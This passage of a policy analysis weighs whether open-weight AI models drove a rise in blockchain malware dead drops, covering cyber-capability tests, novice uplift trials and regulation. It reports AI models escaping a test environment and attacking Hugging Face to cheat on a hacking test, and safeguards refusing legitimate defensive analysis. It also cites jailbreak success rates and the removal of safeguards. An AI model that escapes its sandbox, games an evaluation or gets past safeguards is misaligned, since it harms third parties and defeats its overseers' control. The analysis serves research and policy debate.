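One part of the comparison uses 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a flaw in a program or attacking a website. A technical person with little security experience could typically solve 18 of them, while eight require more than ten years' experience. Every model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

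The other part uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with weaknesses built in. One, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and was not the best model at hacking even when it was new. So the published gap of four to seven months applies to GLM-5.2 on both kinds of test, but to V4-Pro only on the short tasks.

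AISI puts less weight on the ranges because it used only a few. A model that stalls partway may lack a hacking skill or may have lost track of a long plan, and the results don't show which. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

An older result from AISI's internal tests is more relevant to the 440% figure. In those tests, open-weight models from January to September 2025 trailed the leading closed models by six to ten months. If that held for the models released in July 2025, they matched closed models from between September 2024 and January 2025. An attacker could then have gotten the same level of help with hacking from a closed service at least six months before Kimi K2 came out, if the service's safeguards allowed it. The July releases could have let attackers use that level of ability without a developer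 monitoring them.

The open models in the 2026 comparison were also much cheaper. At list prices, a full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, the average cost was 28 cents for V4-Pro and $12.50 for Opus 4.5. Savings of this size could matter to a group that runs AI agents around the clock, but would hardly matter to someone who needs a few dozen lines of code once.

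Other testers find gaps of roughly similar size. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading US models, though that estimate also covers science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI's estimate deserves more trust because CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and some of them are not public, which makes it hard for a developer to tune a model to them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) agrees with AISI that the model's hacking ability was close to that of Opus 4.6. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, bases the estimate in its title on a newer Z.ai model, GLM-5.3.

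Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has since moved ahead of GLM-5.2. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers also asked it to write exploits for 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, which the best models achieved for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes K3 as more reliable than GLM-5.2 over a long attack, but reports no verified solutions on its hardest set of challenges.

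In October 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company had reduced the model's offensive abilities and planned to publish its weights. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) still rates it level with Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new test ranges with better defences. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kimi completed a 23-step attack on a network with antivirus software on every machine in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. With so few attempts, this difference doesn't show that either model is better. Without a copy of the model from before the reduction, outsiders can't tell how much ability Moonshot removed.

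Neither model solved Zero Energy, the hardest range, which has no deliberately planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two closed OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run with their cyber safeguards switched off.

These newer models can explain little of the published rise in malicious writes. Chainalysis's count probably ended in June 2026, when GLM-5.2 had been out for two weeks and Moonshot had not yet released K3. Attackers would have had V4-Pro for perhaps two or three months. For most of the period, they had only the weaker models of 2025 and early 2026.

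### Models that refuse weakly

Several of these models refuse requests for malware in tests, so Chainalysis's phrase "no restrictions on generating malicious code" is not literally true of them. But their refusals are easy to get around or depend on how openly the user states a criminal purpose.

CAISI tested the models closest in time to the start of the surge. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, covers R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1. R1-0528, the most secure of the three, still answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives ranges of 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for the US models, on requests that included phishing and malware. It also reports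 that the testers ran downloaded weights instead of using DeepSeek's online service, so they tested the models under the same conditions as an attacker with a private copy.

The gap between 94% and 8% supports the idea behind Chainalysis's phrase. But a model with no restrictions wouldn't need a jailbreak, and the 94% doesn't measure how often R1-0528 refused requests made without one. CAISI's US group also included gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. If the 8% covers gpt-oss, an open-weight model can be about as hard to jailbreak as a closed one, at least until someone alters it. DeepSeek's weak refusals would then come more from its training than from its open weights.

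There is less evidence about the other candidates from July 2025. When CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a November 2025 model from the same series as Kimi K2, it tested the model's ability in hacking, programming, science and mathematics and measured its political censorship, but did not test whether it refused malicious requests. The DeepSeek figures may not apply to Moonshot's, Alibaba's or Z.ai's models, because each company trains its own safeguards.

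Tests of a later DeepSeek model, V4-Pro, show that a model can refuse direct requests for harmful help and still offer little real protection. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) gave it requests about cyberattacks, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. It refused all of them when asked directly, but complied in 98 to 100% of cases when they attacked its safeguards, and its answers remained detailed and capable. The quickest of the three attacks took about 15 minutes and no special expertise. Testing only direct requests would have missed this weakness, and testing only jailbreaks would have missed that the model had any working safeguards.

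Whether GLM-5.2 refused a request depended on how it was worded. CAISI gave the model 30 requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, and it refused most of them. Public jailbreaks didn't help much, and the best of them tended to make its answers less detailed. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved writing exploits for browser flaws, without an openly malicious purpose, it never refused, even though each task could run to 300 messages. An attacker who doesn't state a malicious purpose may therefore never encounter the safeguards.

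The newest Kimi models resemble GLM-5.2 on the second kind of task. UK AISI and CAISI report that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacking the simulated network, and Faisal reports that K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks. Security professionals legitimately practise on such networks, so these results don't show what either model would do for someone who openly asked for a password stealer. The results also don't allow a fair comparison with closed models, because AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards before testing it.

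All these rates describe models as their developers released them. CAISI notes that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however strong. "No restrictions" is therefore close to the truth for those users, but often false for a beginner who asks an unmodified copy for malware.

### What AI adds for a novice

Researchers measure how much an AI model helps people, known as uplift, by giving the model to some people and comparing their results with those of people who work without it. A model's test score doesn't show this, because a person using the model may ask the wrong question, misunderstand the answer or give up.

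*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial, which overlapped with the surge. AISI commissioned the trial, for which the research institute RAND recruited 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. Some were novices and others had technical skills. They tried to complete three chains of hacking challenges, and a randomly chosen half had access to AI.

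Hardly anyone completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Most differences in completion were not statistically significant. Novices gained most on the first questions of a chain, which the researchers interpret as AI helping them get started. Those who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, but this difference was also not significant.

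The AI models named in the trial were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all closed. Open models might have helped participants more or less than these did. Half of the people with AI met refusals, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. A privately run model without safeguards would have saved them that effort. But the open models of the time were less capable than GPT-5, and a novice would have had to choose one and perhaps set it up.

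*Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, tested simpler attacks of the kind an opportunistic beginner might try, which makes it more relevant to dead drops. Thirty-eight novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks. Those who received AI-generated code got 0.88 steps further on average than those who had only the internet, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 1.71. A second analysis, which compared the effects task by task, also estimated a benefit, but it was not statistically significant.

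Weaker participants gained more, which fits the claim that AI lowers the barrier to entry. Among people who completed tasks in both settings, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of their gap to the best performers. The study tested ten models from mid-2025, and the three that produced the most usable code, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, are all closed.

Neither study separately estimates the uplift from open-weight models, so the uplift that Chainalysis's explanation relies on remains unmeasured. The results for closed models make it plausible that beginners get a small benefit on simple tasks, but they don't suggest that 2025 chatbots turned many novices into capable attackers.

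In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) later repeated RAND's challenges with Claude Code, an agent that runs commands itself instead of telling the user what to type. Using Sonnet and Opus 4.6, it solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers' prompts contained no real hacking knowledge, and they intervened only when a process got stuck. No novices took part, but one who could install the software could probably have done the same.

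GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks, so it could probably solve many of the same challenges. Nobody has reported trying this. GLM-5.2 also came out only in the last weeks of the period the counts probably cover. If agents let many beginners run attacks with open models, the effect should appear in counts from the second half of 2026.

Results for beginners were less encouraging in a hacking competition. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, 120 teams with AI agents and 958 human-only teams spent up to 72 hours on 36 challenges set by the training company Hack The Box. The AI teams completed more challenges overall. But Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports that experienced teams made the large gains, while less-skilled teams did worse with AI. Teams registered as either AI-assisted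 or human-only, so the two groups may have differed in more than their use of AI. The RAND trial is better evidence about novices because it assigned them at random. The contest's gains for experts are consistent with the possibility that state-linked groups benefited most.

### Hard exploits and easy lookups

All of these tests were meant to measure whether AI can help people break into systems. The blockchain lookup used in a dead drop is ordinary programming, so performance on difficult exploits is a poor guide to how much AI helped with dead drops.

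This weakens one objection to Chainalysis's explanation, namely that the open models of mid-2025 were not good enough at hacking to make a difference. CAISI tested several 2025 models on hacking and ordinary programming. The hacking tests included CVE-Bench, in which a model tries to exploit known flaws, and Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions. The programming tests included SWE-bench Verified, in which a model tries to fix real problems in open-source software.

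| Model | Access | CVE-Bench | Cybench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Open-weight | 26.7% | 16.7% | 25.4% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Open-weight | 36.0% | 35.5% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Open-weight | 36.7% | 40.0% | 54.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open-weight | 50.5% | 40.0% | 56.2% |
| gpt-oss | Open-weight | 42.2% | 49.5% | 42.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | 66.7% | 46.9% | 66.7% |
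| GPT-5 | Closed | 65.6% | 73.5% | 63.0% |

DeepSeek V3.1 trailed GPT-5 by more than 33 percentage points on the hacking puzzles but by only about eight on ordinary repairs. A model that can find and fix a fault in a large, unfamiliar program more than half the time should have little trouble with a contract that stores one line of text. The table also shows that DeepSeek's score for ordinary repairs more than doubled between R1 and V3.1, in well under a year, so the open models of summer 2025 were much better at programming than those of the previous winter.

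The repair scores probably overstate the open models' ability somewhat, because SWE-bench Verified is public and a model may have seen some of its problems in training. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%, although they were only five points apart on SWE-bench Verified. But a model that does best on code resembling its training data is still well suited to writing the lookup code for a dead drop, because that code is standard.

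But if the task is that easy, better models should make little difference. A programmer who can already write the lookup in ten minutes gains almost nothing from a model that scores 55% instead of 25% on much harder work. Older models could probably write it too, and so could someone copying from a tutorial. The July releases could have caused a surge through their programming ability only if they did something that attackers needed and couldn't get from R1, a closed model or a search engine, and writing a simple contract is unlikely to qualify.

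The same reasoning applies to refusals, because such harmless-looking code shouldn't trigger even strong safeguards. DeepSeek's weak safeguards could help someone who wanted a password stealer or a convincing phishing message, but they don't by themselves explain why attackers would move to blockchains.

A stronger model could still have helped attackers run more campaigns by doing some of the harder work around the lookup. The cyber ranges test this kind of sustained work better than short puzzles do. AISI found in 2026 that open models were furthest behind on these ranges, so the weaker open models of 2025 are less likely to have had a large effect.

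The small average gain that Che and colleagues measured could matter a great deal to a beginner or not at all. If a beginner has working malware but is stuck on the blockchain lookup, one extra step completes the campaign. If they rent malware with the lookup built in, there is no step left for AI to help with. A beginner who gets stuck earlier, while trying to infect the first device, won't get as far as writing to a blockchain.

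Researchers could test this directly with a harmless version of the task, asking novices to store a line of text on a test blockchain, write a program that reads it, and then change the text without changing the program. They could randomly assign participants to use only the internet, an open model from 2024, an open model from July 2025, or a closed model. If many more participants succeeded with the July 2025 model than with the 2024 one, the results would support Chainalysis's choice of date. If nearly everyone succeeded with either model, or with a tutorial, some other part of the attack would have to explain the surge.

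## What the finding adds to the debate over releasing open models

When Chainalysis published its count in September 2026, governments and AI companies had been arguing for months about whether developers should release the weights of powerful models. Most of that debate concerns models that can find and exploit software flaws, which is much harder than storing a server address on a blockchain. Proof that open models had caused a fivefold rise in any malicious activity would still be relevant, but the 440% figure doesn't prove that. Dead drops are nonetheless useful for testing the arguments on both sides, because researchers know how the technique works and roughly who uses it.

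### The case for restricting release

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, because developers lose control once they publish the weights (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. Moonshot could not do that with Kimi K2, even under orders from Beijing, because the copies are on other people's computers.

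A developer also can't see or ban the people using a private copy of an open model. Kamluk described this privacy in Claims Journal, and it could be useful to someone running a dead drop, because the work goes on for months. An operator who regularly asked a closed model for help replacing servers would leave a long record with its developer, who could search it after a single report of abuse.

The third argument is about safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested a Z.ai model released in August 2026. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers published through Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but government testers had found similar weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. Someone with a private copy can also remove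 the safeguards altogether. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China (2026) puts the cost at a few thousand dollars in computing.

Developers of closed models can also choose who gets a new ability first. Anthropic initially gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who, according to Fasano and colleagues, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had anything comparable. This head start is a strong argument for closed models where there are flaws to fix, but it has little bearing on dead drops, which don't exploit a flaw in the blockchain that defenders could repair.

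Supporters of restriction can also point to real attacks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers at Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The House committees cite breaches of several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Both cases are better evidence that open tools help attackers than the 440% figure is, because investigators identified the tools. However, an open-source agent is only the software that directs a model, and it can often direct a closed model just as well.

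### The case for open release

Defenders sometimes need a model that they can run privately and that won't refuse to examine an attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes such a case. In July 2026 the company, which hosts open models and datasets, discovered that an attacker had used a malicious dataset to run code on one of its machines. The attacker then collected the company's cloud credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. An AI agent system carried out the whole attack in many thousands of actions.

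Hugging Face's staff wanted AI to help them analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. So the staff ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on the company's own hardware. With its help, they reconstructed the timeline, identified which credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. The attacker's data, and the credentials it contained, never left the company's systems.

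Hugging Face did not know at the time which model had attacked it. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that it was attacked by OpenAI models undergoing a hacking test with their safeguards switched off. The models had broken out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test. The attack therefore came from closed models, and a Chinese open-weight model helped with the defence.

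According to Hugging Face, the agents' command-and-control system ran on public services and moved itself from one to another. If an attacker used a blockchain dead drop to announce each such move, the number of malicious writes could rise. The incident is some of the best evidence that AI can replace servers in this way without a person. But these were closed models, one of them not yet released, and the attack probably came after the period covered by Chainalysis's data.

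Hugging Face has an interest in the success of open models, but other defenders describe the same problem. SC Media quotes Krell, of Suzu Labs, who still uses Claude Opus 4.6 for security work because the safeguards on newer models increasingly block legitimate analysis of exploit code. Opus 4.6 is a closed model, so Krell's solution suggests that some defenders need looser safeguards more than open weights. But it works only while Anthropic offers the older model, and it means sending evidence to another company. An analyst unscrambling malware like UNC5342's could run into either difficulty. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

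The other arguments for openness are about cost, research and competition. On 24 July 2026 a group of companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter against broad restrictions. Microsoft organised it, and 235 companies and organisations signed, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The signatories argue that closed models are not inherently safe, because they can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". According to the National CIO Review's *25 Tech Companies Urge U.S. Policymakers Not to Restrict Open-Weight AI Models*, they also argue that outside researchers find weaknesses more easily in a model they can inspect, and that governments should deal with unlawful behaviour through targeted legal action. Fox Business' *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models* adds the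 claim that open models speed up innovation and help the United States compete.

Several signatories would profit from more open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers. But opponents accept part of the economic case. The House committees found that American companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading US systems. The June shutdown of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 also supports the case for open models, because businesses that relied on those two lost them abruptly through no fault of their own. Nobody can take back a model once it has been downloaded, whether by a business or an attacker.

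Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes a position between the two sides. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that he agrees that open models can widen access, competition and customers' control. He rejects the letter's claim that they necessarily make AI safer or favour defenders. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) quotes him as saying that open models "potentially present a higher risk". But he doesn't think a US ban on using Chinese models would help, "because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses", as The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* quotes him. That objection applies fully to hackers working for North Korea or Iran.

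### How much risk open models add

Both sides can be right about what open models make possible and still disagree about how much difference a release makes. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed examining this difference as marginal risk, the risk of misuse that open models add beyond what closed models and older technology, such as web search, already allow. An analyst identifies the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences, then assesses the evidence that open models add to the risk and how easily defenders could deal with the addition, and finally sets out the assumptions behind the answer. Kapoor and colleagues looked at several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, and concluded that existing research was not good enough to measure the marginal risk.

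Dead drops are a narrower threat than "blockchain-assisted cyberattacks" suggests, because they add only durability. The added harm therefore depends on how many devices would otherwise have been cut off, how much longer the operator controls them, and how much the operator steals in that time. Chainalysis's count of writes measures none of these.

Attackers could do a great deal without AI. ClearFake's operators ran blockchain-assisted attacks without it in 2023, and criminals who can't program can rent malware with the blockchain lookup built in. Attackers could also get help from closed models, both with the harmless-looking blockchain code and, as the accounts that Anthropic banned show, with the malware itself.

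What an open model could add to this depends on the attacker.

| Attacker | What they could use without an open model | What an open model could add |
|---|---|---|
| State-linked team | Its own programmers, or a closed model until the developer bans it | Secrecy, and cheap automated upkeep of many campaigns |
| Owner of a malware rental service | Their own programming skill, or a closed model | Faster development without the risk of a ban |
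| Customer of a rental service | A finished product | Help with deceiving victims, but little with the blockchain |
| Beginner working alone | Tutorials, copied code, or a closed model that may refuse to write malware | Malware code from a model with its safeguards removed |

State-linked teams matter most here, because they probably made most of the extra writes. For them, an open model's main advantages are secrecy and low running costs, which it can offer without being better at hacking than a closed model. But the published investigations of dead drop campaigns do not identify any operator using an open-weight model. Even for GlassWorm, where AI use is suspected, they do not identify a particular model.

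Existing defences, such as blocking or monitoring blockchain lookups, work the same way whether a person or a model wrote the malware. AI could still strain them by letting attackers run more campaigns than analysts can follow, so a rise in active campaigns would matter more than a rise in blockchain writes.

The marginal risk of open models for this technique is therefore unknown. The available evidence suggests it was small for the lookup itself and possibly larger for the work around it. A better estimate would require identifying which models the operators used and comparing how long infected devices stayed under control in campaigns with and without those models.

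Some analysts object to judging open models this way. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) argues that the US should look at what Chinese systems can do in absolute terms, "not just how far behind they are". To see why this might matter, suppose that 40 attackers could run a campaign without AI, and that 100 could do so with either an open or a closed model. Removing just one of the models still leaves 100, because attackers can use the other. Each model therefore has a marginal risk of zero, although AI has added 60 attackers.

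In the same example, if closed developers got better at detecting abuse and stopped 50 of those 60, removing the open model would cut the total from 100 to 50. The open model's marginal risk would rise from zero to 50 attackers without any change in the model. So even if open models added little to dead drops in 2025, they could add more as companies like Anthropic improve their monitoring.

### Government policy in late 2026

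In the summer of 2026, the US government seemed close to punishing Chinese AI developers. One of its main tools is the Commerce Department's Entity List. Companies generally need a licence to supply US technology to the foreign organisations on it. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the list, but that the Trump administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Uren reports that in July White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, or training its models on the outputs of American ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". Uren thought some listings seemed certain.

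No listings over distillation had come by mid-October. Zhou describes the US response as a combination of technical defences, limits on government purchasing and support for American alternatives (*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, 2026). In September, The Star reported on legislation to promote US open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (*Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). The same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, of extracting billions of tokens (pieces of text) from American models (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026).

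The pressure increased in November with a new Commerce rule, which restricts sales of US AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* attributes Chinese AI companies' difficulties to this government pressure and a clampdown by their American rivals.

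The House committees published their report on 20 November. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the report's 12 recommendations: an American open-weight initiative, an inventory of the AI components in a product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. The committees' foreword relies on the South Korean bank breaches and Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 to show the danger from hacking. It is unclear whether any official or legislator has cited the 440% figure.

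None of these measures stops a hacker abroad from downloading a model. An Entity List designation restricts what a developer can buy but doesn't prevent it from publishing weights. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, and six months later it released GLM-4.5, one of the candidates for Chainalysis's mid-2025 models. Chip controls and action against distillation might slow the development of future Chinese models, but they don't affect existing ones.

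China could restrict releases more directly. In July, Uren described reports that Beijing was considering export controls on new open-weight models, and argued that the government would not tolerate increasingly dangerous models with removable safeguards for long. Four months later, the House committees wrote only that Beijing had "reportedly considered" limiting overseas access to its most advanced models. Meanwhile, some developers have tightened their terms. According to the committees, new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, but criminals can ignore this requirement.

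The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Kimi K2, Qwen3-Coder and GLM-4.5 came out in the weeks before that date, so their developers have until August 2027 to comply. The Act exempts open models from some documentation duties unless they pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them and reduce serious risks. Kimi K2 probably falls below the threshold. Moonshot reported 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, which implies about 3 × 10^24 operations at the usual estimate of six per parameter per token.

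Britain has no comparable law. AISI tests models but can't order a developer to withhold one. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* that Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, warned in June that open models might be only five to seven months behind the leading systems, which could make it harder for regulators to deal with AI-assisted attacks.

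### What the options would do about dead drops

Restricting future releases would do little to stop blockchain lookups, because attackers already have models that can write the code and can also write it without one. A restriction could limit how well attackers automate the rest of a campaign if it applied in the country where the models are developed. A Chinese export control, for example, could keep the next strong Chinese model off the internet. A US rule against using Chinese models would mostly bind American businesses, and North Korean hackers could still download whatever Chinese companies publish.

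Testing before release has more support. In its statement on open weights, Anthropic calls for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The timing matters most for open models, because a developer can't correct a mistake in copies that people have already downloaded. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, only four days before the date Moonshot had given for releasing the weights, and neither body could have stopped the release.

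A test aimed at dead drops would be hard to design. If it blocked the release of any model that can write a contract for storing text, it would block nearly every model that can program. Testers could instead check whether a model can keep a simulated network of infected machines running while defenders repeatedly take down its servers. But much of that work, such as noticing that a server has failed, setting up another and updating the record that points to it, is ordinary system administration. Developers can train a model to refuse when someone states a criminal purpose, but users can remove that training from an open-weight model.

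Limits on hosting would affect attackers who can't run a large model themselves. Lawfare mentions a proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) makes a broader case for acting through the firms that provide access to models. The threat of losing an account could deter a beginner who rents access to Kimi K2, but it would make little difference to a state-linked group with its own servers. Liability based on a model's nationality would also be poorly targeted, because the beginner could switch to an American open model, while a small security team without expensive hardware could lose access to GLM-5.2 when it needed it.

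Helping defenders doesn't require knowing whether an attacker used a model, or which one. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Diana Kelley of Noma Security says that no leading AI provider offers verified incident responders a way past its safeguards. She recommends that defenders keep a vetted model on their own hardware as a backup. Uren notes that Anthropic and OpenAI give selected security firms access to advanced models for finding flaws, so extending such programmes to incident response seems feasible. With that access, analysts could unscramble captured malware sooner, extract the contract address and warn other organisations.

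Blockchain monitoring is the only one of these options that deals directly with the writes, and it works equally well against state-linked groups and beginners. Once investigators know an operator's contract, they can see each new server address as soon as the malware can. They still need a hosting company to shut down the server, or the services that relay lookups to stop answering requests for that contract. Since some of those services ignored Google's warnings, a legal duty to act on credible reports could help more than another monitoring product. That duty would have to cover most of the large services, or malware like UNC5342's would switch to one that still answered.
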